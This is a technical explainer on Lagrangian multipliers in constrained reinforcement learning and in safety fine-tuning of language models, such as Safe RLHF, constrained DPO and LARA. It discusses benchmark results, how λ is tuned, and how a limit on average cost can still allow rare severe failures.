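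These scores do not show how many runs broke the limit. A run that ends below the limit counts as zero excess, so it doesn't offset a run that ends above it. Even a method whose runs ended just above and just below the limit would therefore have a small positive score.

The final scores also don't show the costs incurred during training. *Case Study*, in the documentation of the safe reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe, plots the costs of all training episodes for several algorithms on four tasks, with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian's costs fluctuated widely and reached larger extremes, which *Case Study* attributes to the difficulty of choosing λ's starting value and learning rate. A PID-controlled multiplier, which also reacts to the current excess over the limit, markedly reduced the extremes. However, the plots omit data points beyond three standard deviations, so the worst episodes are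 missing.

### Eight tasks at two limits each

Spoor and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with ten seeds per setting. In four of their eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the Point robot has to steer around dangerous areas or objects. In the other four, a simulated body has to run forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

They first trained policies with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ between 0.1 and 10, in 2,000 runs. From these results they drew a smoothed curve of reward against cost and, for each limit, chose the fixed λ that should meet it. Another 480 runs compared this fixed λ with the ordinary update, which they call gradient ascent, and with PID control. The table gives the average final costs, with an asterisk on those above the limit.

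| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Point Circle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Point Goal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5* |
| Point Goal | 25 | 25.5* | 25.5* | 30.8* |
| Point Button | 10 | 11.4* | 7.8 | 15.6* |
| Point Button | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7* | 24.9 |
| Point Push | 10 | 11.9* | 8.9 | 10.7* |
| Point Push | 25 | 28.1* | 25.4* | 20.4 |
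| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6* |
| Hopper | 400 | 428.9* | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8* |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410.2* | 381.7 | 417.8* |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | 27.8* | 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 506.3* | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings with a fixed λ, 4 with gradient ascent and 7 with PID. In its four violations, gradient ascent exceeded the limit by only 1 to 11 percent. PID's worst result was on Point Goal, where its cost averaged 27.5 against a limit of 10. With a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded it on Point Goal, although the fixed λ and gradient ascent were only about 2 percent over.

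The fixed λ did badly even though Spoor and colleagues chose it from a large sweep. On Point Circle it produced a cost of 4.8, well below the limit of 25. Few developers could run such a sweep, so the ordinary update did better than a penalty chosen with more information than most would have.

### Single runs vary more than the averages

A developer usually keeps one run, so the spread across seeds matters as much as the average. With gradient ascent on Hopper, the average cost was 24.5 against a limit of 25, but the standard deviation across seeds was 6.2. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 47 percent of such runs would end above the limit.

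The same rough calculation for all 16 settings suggests that about 42 percent of gradient-ascent runs and about half of PID runs ended above the limit. Rates like these are expected because the update steers the cost towards the limit from both sides. If the errors were symmetric, a method whose average cost equalled the limit would break it half the time.

An average below the limit can also hide serious failures when results vary widely between runs. On HalfCheetah with a fixed λ, the average cost was 284 against a limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 428. Since cost can't be negative, a standard deviation that large means at least one run ended above 400. Each seed's figure is an average over the last 5 percent of training, or roughly 88 rounds of policy updates, so the individual policies probably varied even more.

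### Why PID did badly here

Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of PID gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. They describe this as the most common configuration in practice and list the lack of other settings as a limitation.

With these gains, λ may have risen too slowly. On Point Goal with a limit of 10, the final excess was 17.5, which raises the accumulated part of λ by 0.00175 per update. At that rate, λ would take about 570 updates to rise by 1, and the whole run had only 1,750. λ started at 1, while the fixed λ chosen for this limit was 4.67.

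The proportional term was also too weak to provide useful damping. An excess of 17.5 adds only 0.00175 to λ, no more than one extra update of the accumulated term. Stooke and colleagues had tested two positive values of K_P, 0.25 and 1, which are at least 2,500 times larger. The comparison is weak evidence against PID control in general, but it shows how badly a standard-looking configuration can fail.

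Someone watching only the reward would have missed PID's failure to meet the limit. On Point Goal with a limit of 10, PID earned a reward of 22.3, while gradient ascent met the limit and earned 6.6. Gradient ascent earned about as much as PID, 22.8, only when the limit was 25.

### How a bad setting shows up

A developer can often identify a bad setting by plotting λ, cost and reward together. The signs below follow from how the updates work, and several have more than one possible cause.

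| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | Cost climbs far above the limit early in training | Cost starts near zero and reward stays flat until λ falls |
| Step size for λ | λ is still rising at the end while cost exceeds the limit, or both move in long, wide swings | λ jumps up and down, and reward falls |
| Cap on λ | λ stays at the cap while cost exceeds the limit | One bad stretch drives λ so high that the policy stops learning the task |
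| Policy learning rate | Reward improves slowly and smoothly | Reward and cost fluctuate sharply |
| Episodes per update | λ jitters without a regular cycle | λ changes too rarely to keep up with the policy |

SafePO starts λ at 0.001 by default, while Spoor and colleagues started it at 1. Both divide the combined update by 1 + λ, so the cost initially has a weight of 0.1 percent in SafePO and 50 percent in theirs. A low starting value gives the policy time to learn the task, but the policy may also learn unsafe behavior that a higher λ must later undo. That makes a low value a poor choice if early violations can hurt someone.

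**Step size and optimiser.** The same step size can have different effects depending on the optimiser. SafePO updates λ with Adam. OmniSafe lets the user choose any PyTorch optimiser, although its documentation gives the plain formula. If the cost stayed 25 above the limit and the step size were 0.035, the plain formula would raise λ from near zero to 4 in five updates, while Adam would need around 115. Spoor and colleagues report the plain formula and a step size of 0.035 but do not name the optimiser, so someone reproducing their results would have to check the code.

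Adam can also delay the response to a new violation. If the cost has been 20 below the limit for a long time, with λ at zero, and then rises to 5 above, Adam's running average of the gradients, with its usual settings, still pushes λ down for the next 15 updates. λ therefore stays at zero, and the policy is not penalised for exceeding the limit. Adam can also delay the response when a long violation ends. If the cost has been 50 above the limit and then falls to 5 below, λ keeps rising for another 22 updates.

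OmniSafe sets no upper bound on the multiplier λ by default. Spoor and colleagues capped it at 100 in their PID runs. When the code divides by 1 + λ, a λ of 100 already gives the cost 99 percent of the weight, so a higher cap would hardly change the policy update. But it would let λ build up further and then take longer to come down.

**Scaling.** Spoor and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient so that it has the same length as the reward gradient. The policy then moves in the direction

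(reward gradient − λ × β × cost gradient) / (1 + λ)

where β is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. At λ = 1, reward and cost therefore pull equally hard in every task. This gives λ a comparable meaning across tasks, but it does not make one value suitable for all of them. The fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues chose still ranged from 0.07 for Hopper at a limit of 400 to 7.95 for Point Button at a limit of 10.

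Normalising rewards is another option, but SafePO reports that it did not always help, particularly on Hopper and Walker2d, whereas normalising the robot's observations helped consistently. If the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, the correct λ changes whenever that estimate changes. If the code normalises costs, the λ update must still compare the limit with costs in their original units, or it will enforce a different limit from the one the developer intended.

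In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for the Point and Car robots. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. A policy whose true average cost is 25 will then often appear to cost less than 20 or more than 30 because of sampling noise. Quadrupling the batch halves the standard error but also makes updates to λ less frequent. A developer can test whether fluctuations are noise by running one frozen policy for several batches. If the measured cost varies as much as it did during training, changing λ's step size won't remove the variation.

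### Matching the policy's learning rate to λ

The best learning rate for the policy can depend on λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with λ fixed at 1 or 5. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0003 left the car over the limit and 0.0006 worked better, but at λ = 5 the lower rate worked better.

A larger λ multiplies the cost gradient, so the Lagrangian can change more sharply as the policy's weights change. A step that was safe at λ = 1 may overshoot at λ = 5. Chen and colleagues derive two rules that shrink the policy's learning rate as λ grows. In practice, they use

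0.001 / (λ + 3)  or  0.015 / (λ + 6)²

Both formulas cut the learning rate by more than half as λ rises from 0 to 5, the first from 0.00033 to 0.000125 and the second from 0.00042 to 0.000124. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian curves upwards everywhere when written as a quantity to minimise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally untrue in reinforcement learning, although it may hold near a local solution.

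Tests of the rules covered four tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and PID control for λ. The adaptive rates beat every constant rate tried on two tasks and roughly matched the best one on the other two. A constant rate of 0.0001 was stable but slow and earned little reward, while 0.001 caused large fluctuations or worse average results.

A second test, on the car task, measured sensitivity to tuning. Chen and colleagues multiplied a constant rate of 0.00025 and the top number in each adaptive rule by the same eight factors, from 0.2 to 4, and ran each version five times.

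| Learning rate | Average reward | Spread of reward across the eight versions | Average cost | Versions over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 9.0 | 3 of 8 |
| First adaptive rule | 529 | 16 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Second adaptive rule | 531 | 15 | 9.9 | 3 of 8 |

The adaptive rules made the reward much less sensitive to tuning, but they did not make the policies more likely to meet the limit. All three methods broke the limit when the factor was 1.6. So a higher or more stable reward is poor evidence that a learning-rate rule has improved safety.

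### Several limits at once

Safety Gym's main results are limited evidence about problems with several limits, because Ray and colleagues combined every kind of unsafe contact into one cost. OmniSafe's guide to Lagrangian methods lists handling multiple costs as one of their weaknesses. When there are several limits, each has its own λ, but every λ affects the same policy.

The gradients of different constraints can partly cancel. Suppose two constraints each push the policy with a strength of 1. If they push in the same direction, the total strength is 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so they mostly oppose each other, the total is only about 0.63. Both multipliers may then keep rising while the policy barely moves. Near-duplicate constraints cause the opposite problem, because their multipliers add up and the policy changes as if a single multiplier had risen twice as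 fast.

In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested how this affects PID tuning. A simulated ball had to roll in a circle while staying inside a boundary and between a minimum and a maximum speed. They tried all 30 combinations of two K_P values, five K_I values and three K_D values, with five seeds each. The method also adjusted the gradients to reduce conflicts between constraints.

Only a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs relatively steady near their limits. Stooke and colleagues found a much wider range of workable gains with one constraint, so Lim and Yoo suggest that PID's robustness weakens when several constraints interact. However, each of Lim and Yoo's published curves averages over all the other gains, so a few bad combinations could hide a good one. They also tested only one task.

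In that search, all three constraints shared the same gains. Giving each constraint its own gains from the same lists would create 27,000 (30³) combinations. A developer could not test them all and would have to tune one constraint at a time, even though changing one multiplier can alter the best setting for another.

Lim and Yoo also compared finished policies on circle tasks with limits on the boundary and maximum speed. Even with only these two limits, both PPO-Lagrangian versions, which used PID control, were unstable and failed to follow the circle reliably, so they left them out of later experiments. They designed the comparison to test their own rival method, and the baselines may not have had the best possible tuning.

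### Training to a stricter limit

A method that tracks the limit closely will often end slightly above it, so a developer can train with a stricter limit than required. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it directly. Their results at two limits give a rough idea of how much reward is lost by training with a stricter limit. The table compares the average rewards with gradient ascent.

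| Task | Stricter and looser limits | Reward at stricter limit | Reward at looser limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10, 25 | 42.4 | 41.8 | +2% |
| Point Goal | 10, 25 | 6.6 | 22.8 | −71% |
| Point Button | 10, 25 | 0.5 | 5.6 | −92% |
| Point Push | 10, 25 | 0.6 | 4.4 | −87% |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0% |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | 3,128 | 3,400 | −8% |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | 2,746 | 2,940 | −7% |
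| Ant | 25, 400 | 3,387 | 2,727 | +24% |

A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gains on Point Circle and Ant must come from imperfect training. The small losses on the other running tasks may also be misleading. On Walker2d, PID earned a reward of 4,089 while exceeding the looser cost limit by only 4 percent, which suggests gradient ascent did not make full use of that limit.

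These gaps between limits are much larger than most developers would need. Gradient ascent overshot the limit of 25 on Point Goal by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between seeds. If both figures stayed the same, training with a limit of about 23.6 would keep roughly 95 percent of runs below 25. Reward changed by about 1 point per unit of cost between the two limits, so this margin would reduce reward by about 1.4 points, or 6 percent.

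On Point Button, where the average overshoot was 1.7 and the standard deviation was 2.3, the same calculation gives a training limit of about 19.5 and a loss of 27 percent. Both estimates assume that the spread does not grow as the limit tightens. On Point Goal, the spread was more than four times as large at a limit of 10, so a developer would need to repeat the runs at the new limit to check this assumption.

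Another option is to train several models and keep one that passes a fresh test. This avoids giving up reward in advance, but it takes several times as much training and works only if some runs meet the limit. On Point Goal at a limit of 25, about four in five gradient-ascent runs exceed the limit by the bell-curve estimate, so all runs in a batch of five would fail about 38 percent of the time.

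A stricter limit also does little to correct a multiplier that updates too slowly. When Spoor and colleagues reduced the Point Goal limit from 25 to 10, PID's average cost fell only from 30.8 to 27.5. If the required limit were 25, training with a limit of 10 would therefore still have left the average policy above it. With K_I at 0.0001, each extra point of excess raises λ by only 0.0001 per update, so a faster update would help far more than a wider margin.

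## How are multipliers used in preference fine-tuning of language models?

Fine-tuning a language model under a safety constraint uses the same loop as training a simulated robot, except that networks trained on human judgements compute the reward and the cost, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In theory, this penalty makes the correct λ much easier to find.

### Fine-tuning from human preferences

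Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that already follows instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, to give the preferred one a higher score. Under the usual assumption, a response that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of comparisons. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write responses with high scores. Because the reward model is imperfect, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model:

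average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses y that the trained model π generates for prompts x. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π more often gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Some early RLHF systems adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. β then acted much like a multiplier for a constraint on drift from the reference model, rather than on harm.

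Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The best policy under the RLHF objective has a known form, in which β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward and trains the model to make it higher for the preferred response.

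### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a safety constraint to RLHF. Their method has four steps.

1. Annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime may win the first ranking and lose the second.
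2. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, so unsafe responses tend to have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.
3. PPO trains the language model on the reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ, with a KL penalty.
4. A moving average of recent costs determines how λ changes.

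Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 percent when they had to give a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a rule that every response must have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. Their update for λ also differs from the standard one:

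ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

Here α is a step size. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive without a separate rule, but it makes the speed of the update depend on λ. Suppose the average cost stays 2 above the limit and α is 0.04. Starting from λ = 1, ten updates raise λ to about 4, and fourteen raise it above 60 unless the code caps it. Starting from λ = 0.01, λ takes about 1,240 updates to return to 1. A long period with costs below the limit can therefore leave the model with almost no protection against a new violation.

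Dividing by 1 + λ would also weaken the KL penalty as λ rose. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues put half of the penalty in the reward and half in the cost, which fixes its weight in the update at β/2. The penalty then grows relative to the reward as λ rises, and is twice as strong at λ = 3 as at λ = 1. The method therefore solves a slightly different problem from one with a constant β.

The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and used the previous round's model as the reference. From the second round, they also tried to elicit harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

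| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

The limit of −3 was not necessarily equally strict in rounds two and three, because each round had its own cost model. The safety labels set only the zero point of the cost scale, not the size of its units.

On a set of evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the model after round three. Based on human judges' comparisons, the model's helpfulness score rose by 364 points and its harmlessness score by 238 on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to rate players from their wins and losses. In the first round, λ was smaller once the model met the limit, as designed.

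The fall to 2.45 percent reflects the whole procedure, including the new labels and the attack prompts. Dai and colleagues give better evidence about λ in a separate comparison, where they trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. As judged by GPT-4, the two lowest and three highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive method. A finer search might have closed the gap, as it might have for the fixed penalties that Ramirez and colleagues tried.

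### Why the KL penalty helps

In the three-policy example, training jumped between a reckless policy and a useless one as λ crossed 1. In the monitoring task, every policy scored the same at the correct multipliers. A KL penalty removes both problems for an ideal policy, one that can give any probability to any response.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give a short proof. For a fixed λ, let s = r − λc be the net score of a response. For a given prompt, every distribution q over responses satisfies

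average of s under q − β KL(q, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(q, π_λ)

where

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The left side is what training tries to maximise. On the right, β log Z does not depend on q, and the last term is zero if q equals π_λ and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore π_λ, the reference model with each response reweighted by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β), and no other policy ties with it.

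The highest value for each prompt is β log Z, so the dual function is

g(λ) = λd + β × (average of log Z over prompts)

Like every dual function, g is convex, and its slope is the limit minus the best policy's average cost. Here g is also smooth, because the probabilities in π_λ change gradually with λ. Its curvature is the variance of the cost among π_λ's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A developer can therefore find the correct λ by binary search, checking at each step whether the average cost is above the limit and then halving the range.

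The developer can do this search before training. Z is the average of exp(s/β) over the reference model's responses, so the developer can estimate Z by scoring a sample of those responses instead of training a new policy for each λ.

A small example shows how β affects the search. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and the reference model gives each half the time. The bold reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the cautious reply has a reward and cost of 0. The average cost equals the share of bold replies, and its limit is 0.2. Under the best policy for a given λ, the odds of a bold reply are exp((2 − λ)/β) to 1.

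| λ | Share of bold replies, β = 1 | Share of bold replies, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 73% | almost 100% |
| 1.9 | 52% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.14 | 47% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | almost 0% |
| 3.39 | 20% | almost 0% |

Without a KL penalty, the model would switch from always bold to always cautious at λ = 2, and no λ would make the policy with 20 percent bold replies the only optimum. With β = 1, the correct λ is 3.39, and setting it 5 percent too low raises the share of bold replies only from 20 to 23 percent. With β = 0.1, the correct λ is 2.14, and the same relative error raises the share to 42 percent, more than twice the limit. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, though the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores. A larger β makes errors in λ less harmful, but it also keeps the model closer to the reference model, including any bad behavior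 that model has.

A trained network only approximates π_λ, because it shares its weights across prompts. Li and colleagues' optimistic method converges exactly only for ideal policies, and they point out that the problem is no longer concave once the weights are the variables. Training may then stop at a policy whose average cost differs from the one the dual function predicts.

Estimating Z from samples adds another error. With β = 0.1, a response whose net score is 1 point higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much in the average. A few rare responses can therefore dominate Z, and a small sample may miss them all.

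### Solving for λ before training

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* turns the formula into a two-stage training method. The method first finds λ from scored samples of the reference model's responses, then trains the language model once with λ fixed. The constraint requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. A practical advantage of this constraint is that adding a constant to all safety scores for a prompt does not change it.

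The main version, MoCAN, uses existing reward and safety models. After finding λ, it draws pairs of responses and randomly picks a winner in each pair, with odds that depend on the responses' combined reward and safety scores. It then trains the language model on these artificial preferences with DPO.

The experiments used Alpaca-7B and the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The dual calculation used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. For eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, the paper compared the predicted safety gain with the gain measured in a model trained at the corresponding λ. The predictions were close to the measured gains, and the trained models nearly met their margins. This is encouraging evidence that the theory for ideal policies can describe a real network. But the paper used the same cost model to choose λ and to score the trained models, so the test does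 not show whether people would judge the responses safer by the same amount.

In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, MoCAN was safer at each level of helpfulness than the alternatives tested, including the first-round Safe RLHF model. The comparison did not include the third-round model, which had benefited from the attack prompts.

The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts when the margins were reasonably large. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too high, particularly for strict margins. A small sample may contain few very safe responses, so reweighting it lowers the average cost less, and the search needs a larger λ to meet the constraint. This error makes the model less helpful but tends to make it safer.

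The second version, PeCAN, works without separate reward and safety models. The developer uses DPO to train one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then takes β log(π/π_ref) from each as the helpfulness or safety score. PeCAN performed slightly worse than MoCAN, mainly because these scores were inaccurate.

A one-shot method cannot correct λ if the trained network turns out less safe than predicted. Zhang and colleagues, whose proof about networks allows for a "parametrization gap", extended the approach to several rounds. Each further round lets the developer adjust λ based on the network that training produced, but it requires more training.

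### Constraints inside DPO

DPO needs preferences based on the combined score r − λc, but annotators have only compared responses on helpfulness and harm separately. An earlier method, constrained DPO, trains reward and cost models and uses them to generate new preferences for each λ, so every update of λ requires another DPO run. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* also criticises the method because its λ update lacks the rule that keeps λ at or above zero.

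The formula for π_λ offers a cheaper route, because the exponential splits into two factors:

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(−λc/β)

The first factor turns the reference model into the best model for helpfulness alone. The second reweights that model towards safer responses. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and safety second. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this relationship, but the developer has to know the correct λ in advance.

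*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* builds on the same idea and adds an update for λ. The method first trains a helpful model with ordinary DPO, then trains on the safety comparisons with a loss that contains the helpful model, the reference model and λ. The reference model cancels out, so the second step is ordinary DPO with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the coefficient that keeps the trained model close to it. At β = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers this coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025, so the model can move further from the helpful one to become safer.

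This method trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains three: a reward model, a cost model and the final language model. Nearly all the experiments fit on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the eight 80-gigabyte processors the paper cites for Safe RLHF.

In the version with a proof, annotators judge whether sampled responses from the current model are safe, and the algorithm uses these judgments to update the multiplier λ after each round. After K rounds, it returns one of the K models at random, so the guarantee applies to the mixture of the K models. The bounds on lost reward and excess cost contain a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, plus error terms for limited human feedback and for responses that the preference data do not cover.

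The experiments departed from that procedure. Most used a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive version started from the model trained at λ = 2 and ran for 20 steps. It used a published cost model instead of human judges and capped λ at 10. During these steps, λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it.

On a test set of safety-related prompts, the models with λ fixed at 2, 3 or 4 beat most earlier methods but not the third-round Safe RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, both versions scored higher than every other method. The paper also reports that the 20 adaptive steps greatly improved on the model with λ = 2.

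Its tables make that last claim doubtful. The table below shows average scores on the safety-related prompts, where higher is better in both columns. The limit and the harmlessness scores come from different cost models, so the table doesn't show whether a run met its limit.

| Setting | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
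| Adaptive λ, limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive λ, limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |

At the paper's recommended limit of 1.495, the adaptive version scored far worse than the fixed λ = 3 on both measures. This is hard to reconcile with the reported improvement, so it is unclear whether adapting λ helps here.

The adaptive version was also very sensitive to the limit. Raising it from 1.495 to 1.5 increased helpfulness by 5.7 points and harmfulness by 1.5 points. Such a small change should hardly matter, so part of the difference may be random variation between short runs. A developer would need to repeat each run several times before choosing a limit this precisely.

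### Multipliers without retraining

A developer can also use the formula for π_λ to steer a language model without changing its weights. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, finds λ by binary search on a sample of scored responses. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates several responses, and the software returns the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Changing the cost limit requires only a new search for λ, but every reply takes several times as much computation.

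*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies multipliers while a model generates text, and notes that finding λ by repeated updates at that stage would take too much computation. LARA avoids this by calculating λ once in advance.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts, with 20 responses to each. They then chose among 20 responses for every test prompt. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights.

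| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost measured |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The average cost met every achievable limit. λ rose slowly at first, then tenfold between the limits of −4.25 and −4.50, as the slack approached zero. The bound from Slater's condition predicts this behaviour, and developers can use it to find out with little effort which limits a model can meet.

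For most limits above −4.5, the cost ended about 0.13 below the limit, so the method gave up a little helpfulness unnecessarily. This was probably partly because Chittepu and colleagues deliberately used a high estimate of λ, the 97.5th percentile over repeated resampling of the calibration data. Having only 20 responses per prompt probably also contributed, since λ was too high with that many responses in the one-shot experiments.

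Chittepu and colleagues argue that λ corresponds to the exact solution when the software chooses among complete responses. The correspondence is not exact, because π_λ samples responses according to their weights, while LARA always takes the top one. Other decoding methods apply the score to each token as the model writes. Chittepu and colleagues describe this use of λ as a heuristic, because the correct probability for a token would depend on every possible way of finishing the response, which no one can calculate. With Llama-3.2-3B, the token-level methods were less helpful than the unmodified model when reward and cost models did the scoring.

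The theorem about small calibration samples gives little practical assurance. Suppose rewards, costs and λ are at most 1 in absolute value and β is 1. With 20 responses per prompt, one term of the bound alone allows an error of about 345 in an average cost that cannot exceed 1. The measured costs in the table are much better evidence that the calibration works.

In a comparison on 1,024 prompts, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA came closest to that balance among the methods that do not change the model's weights. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method that swaps the preferred and rejected responses when only the rejected one is safe.

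GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave almost the same ratings whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. A judge that doesn't separate the two qualities well would miss a trade-off between them. But the result also fits a less favourable explanation, in which a higher λ mostly selects responses that the cost model scores favourably, whether or not they are safer.

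LARA keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. Related methods require high statistical confidence that the constraint holds, or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

### Newer algorithms and larger models

Many developers now train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average, so it needs no critic network. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) adds multipliers to GRPO for models that translate questions into database queries. Each round updates the model with GRPO, then the multipliers, one per constraint. The paper's bound on the duality gap, like that of Paternain and colleagues, depends mainly on how closely the network can represent the policies it needs.

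When an algorithm compares responses within a group, subtracting the average removes any cost that all the responses share, however large λ is. A prompt to which the model always responds equally harmfully would keep pushing λ up but give the model no training signal about harm. The higher λ would make the model more cautious on other prompts, where the responses do differ in cost. Sampling more varied responses, or adding safe examples written by people, would give the algorithm differences in cost to compare.

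The results for Safe RLHF, one-shot dualisation, primal-dual DPO and LARA were all measured on open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Safe RLHF's starting model, Alpaca-7B, was also unusually unsafe. More than half of its responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, and Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses. A developer whose model already refuses most dangerous requests has less to gain and sees fewer violations from which to estimate the cost. As an example of the alternative to multipliers, Dai and colleagues cite Meta's open model Llama 2, whose developers had to balance the different scores by hand.

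These experiments are also not fully independent. The three later methods used preference data from the group behind Safe RLHF, and their main evaluations used that group's reward and cost models. If those models all miss the same kind of harmful response, every method could appear to meet a limit while still producing such responses.

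## Does a limit on average cost prevent rare severe failures?

A model can meet a limit on average cost while regularly giving severely harmful responses. Suppose 95 percent of its responses have a cost of −2, and the other 5 percent are severely harmful and have a cost of 30. The average is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 30 = −0.4, so the model meets a limit of 0. The cost model in Safe RLHF tends to give safe responses negative scores, which offset the positive scores of harmful responses in the average.

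The multiplier λ does not correct this, because it falls towards zero while the average cost is below the limit. If severe responses earn more reward, their share can grow to 6.25 percent before the average reaches the limit. That share can be larger when the harmless responses have lower costs. If they cost −4 instead of −2, the limit allows 11.8 percent of responses to cost 30.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". They trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF and scored its answers to test prompts with a cost model. The average cost was −6.92, yet the cost model rated 23 percent of the answers unsafe. They also further trained a model that already met the average cost limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under that limit did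 not make it safer.

### How much an average rules out

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves a general version for costs that cannot be negative. Given a limit μ on the average cost, a higher threshold τ for a severe failure, and a failure rate α, some distribution of costs meets the limit and still exceeds τ with probability α if ατ is less than μ. The proof assigns a cost just above τ to a share α of cases and zero to the rest. For example, with an average limit of 2 and a threshold of 30, 6 percent of responses could be severe failures.

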